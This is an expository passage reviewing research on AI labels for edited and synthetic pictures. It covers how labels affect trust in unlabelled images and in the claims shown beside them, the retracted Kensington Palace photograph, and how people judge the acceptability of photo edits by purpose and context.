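According to Kaptur's *The line we haven't drawn*, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved the labels for lightly edited pictures into a menu after complaints from people who had only retouched a photograph or corrected its colours. Wholly synthetic pictures kept a visible label. A viewer who doesn't open the menu will therefore see no label on a lightly edited photograph, which could affect how credible it seems.

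### Pictures without a label

When some pictures carry an AI label, viewers may assume that the rest are genuine. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that people who had seen labels gave unlabelled pictures slightly higher scores, by 0.057 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the labels' direct effect. The increase was significant for real photographs but not for unlabelled AI pictures. The difference between these two increases was not significant, so the experiment can't show whether real photographs gain more.

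Other experiments found a small gain, but not in every setting. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which surveyed 11,044 people about political news posts, labelling only some pictures also made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change and attributes this to two opposing effects. Seeing labels made people trust unlabelled AI pictures more, but it also made them more suspicious in general.

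Labelling a picture as AI-generated can also affect whether people believe the claim beside it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts with human-made or AI-generated pictures. Labelling the AI pictures reduced belief in false claims shown with them, as intended, but it also made people more hesitant about true claims shown with them. People also became more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled human-made pictures. Participants had partly used the label to judge whether a claim was true, although it was only about how the picture was made.

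Some viewers also miss or disbelieve a label. In one experiment from *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (2026), about 500 people saw a disaster picture labelled as "created by artificial intelligence". When asked afterwards about its origin, 34 of them (about 7 per cent) did not identify it as AI-generated.

### Purpose and acceptability

An edited photograph can be acceptable in one place and not in another, even though it looks equally real in both. In March 2024, Kensington Palace released a family photograph of Kate, Princess of Wales, with her three children. KSL's *Delete a background or smooth out a face?* reports that news agencies including the Associated Press published it, then retracted it over concerns about manipulation. Kate then explained that she occasionally "experimented" with photo editing. Few people would object to such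 retouching in a family album, but The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited* explains that photo agencies follow strict codes. The picture had looked real enough for the agencies to publish, and they withdrew it because of what they learned about how it was made.

Ho and Skarratt's participants also found alteration least acceptable in news, where the descriptions most strongly affected ethical and truth judgements. Each context had only one picture, so some of the difference may come from what the pictures showed.

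The reason for using AI also matters in news. In an experiment with 1,171 people, Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, found that AI-generated news pictures lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, regardless of how the organisation disclosed them. But people responded more favourably when the organisation said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it had done so to save money.

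In interviews for *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), participants likewise judged 15 AI techniques by their purpose and by what they did to the information in a picture. One participant distinguished art from news, and another technical adjustments from fabricated information. A third wanted to exempt routine edits from disclosure but reconsidered after discussing how people could misuse them.

Owners drew similar distinctions about edits to their private photographs. One of Wu and colleagues' participants had the editor extend a fishing photograph to show the whole boat. The edit moved the viewpoint from the side to the bow, and she preferred the new angle. Another was happy with an extended background because it "didn't tamper with the information in my original photo". A participant also welcomed a Hawaiian shirt added to a picture of their partner, partly because he owned a similar one. But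 nine of the twelve participants considered some changes unacceptable, especially those affecting a person's identity or an object that helped them remember the event.

Wu and colleagues did not collect separate acceptability ratings, so these objections may have lowered the realness scores for faces. Future studies could ask owners whether an edited picture looks like an ordinary photograph and whether they would keep it in the family album. If altered faces scored lower only on the second question, the owners would be objecting to the change itself, not to how real it looked.
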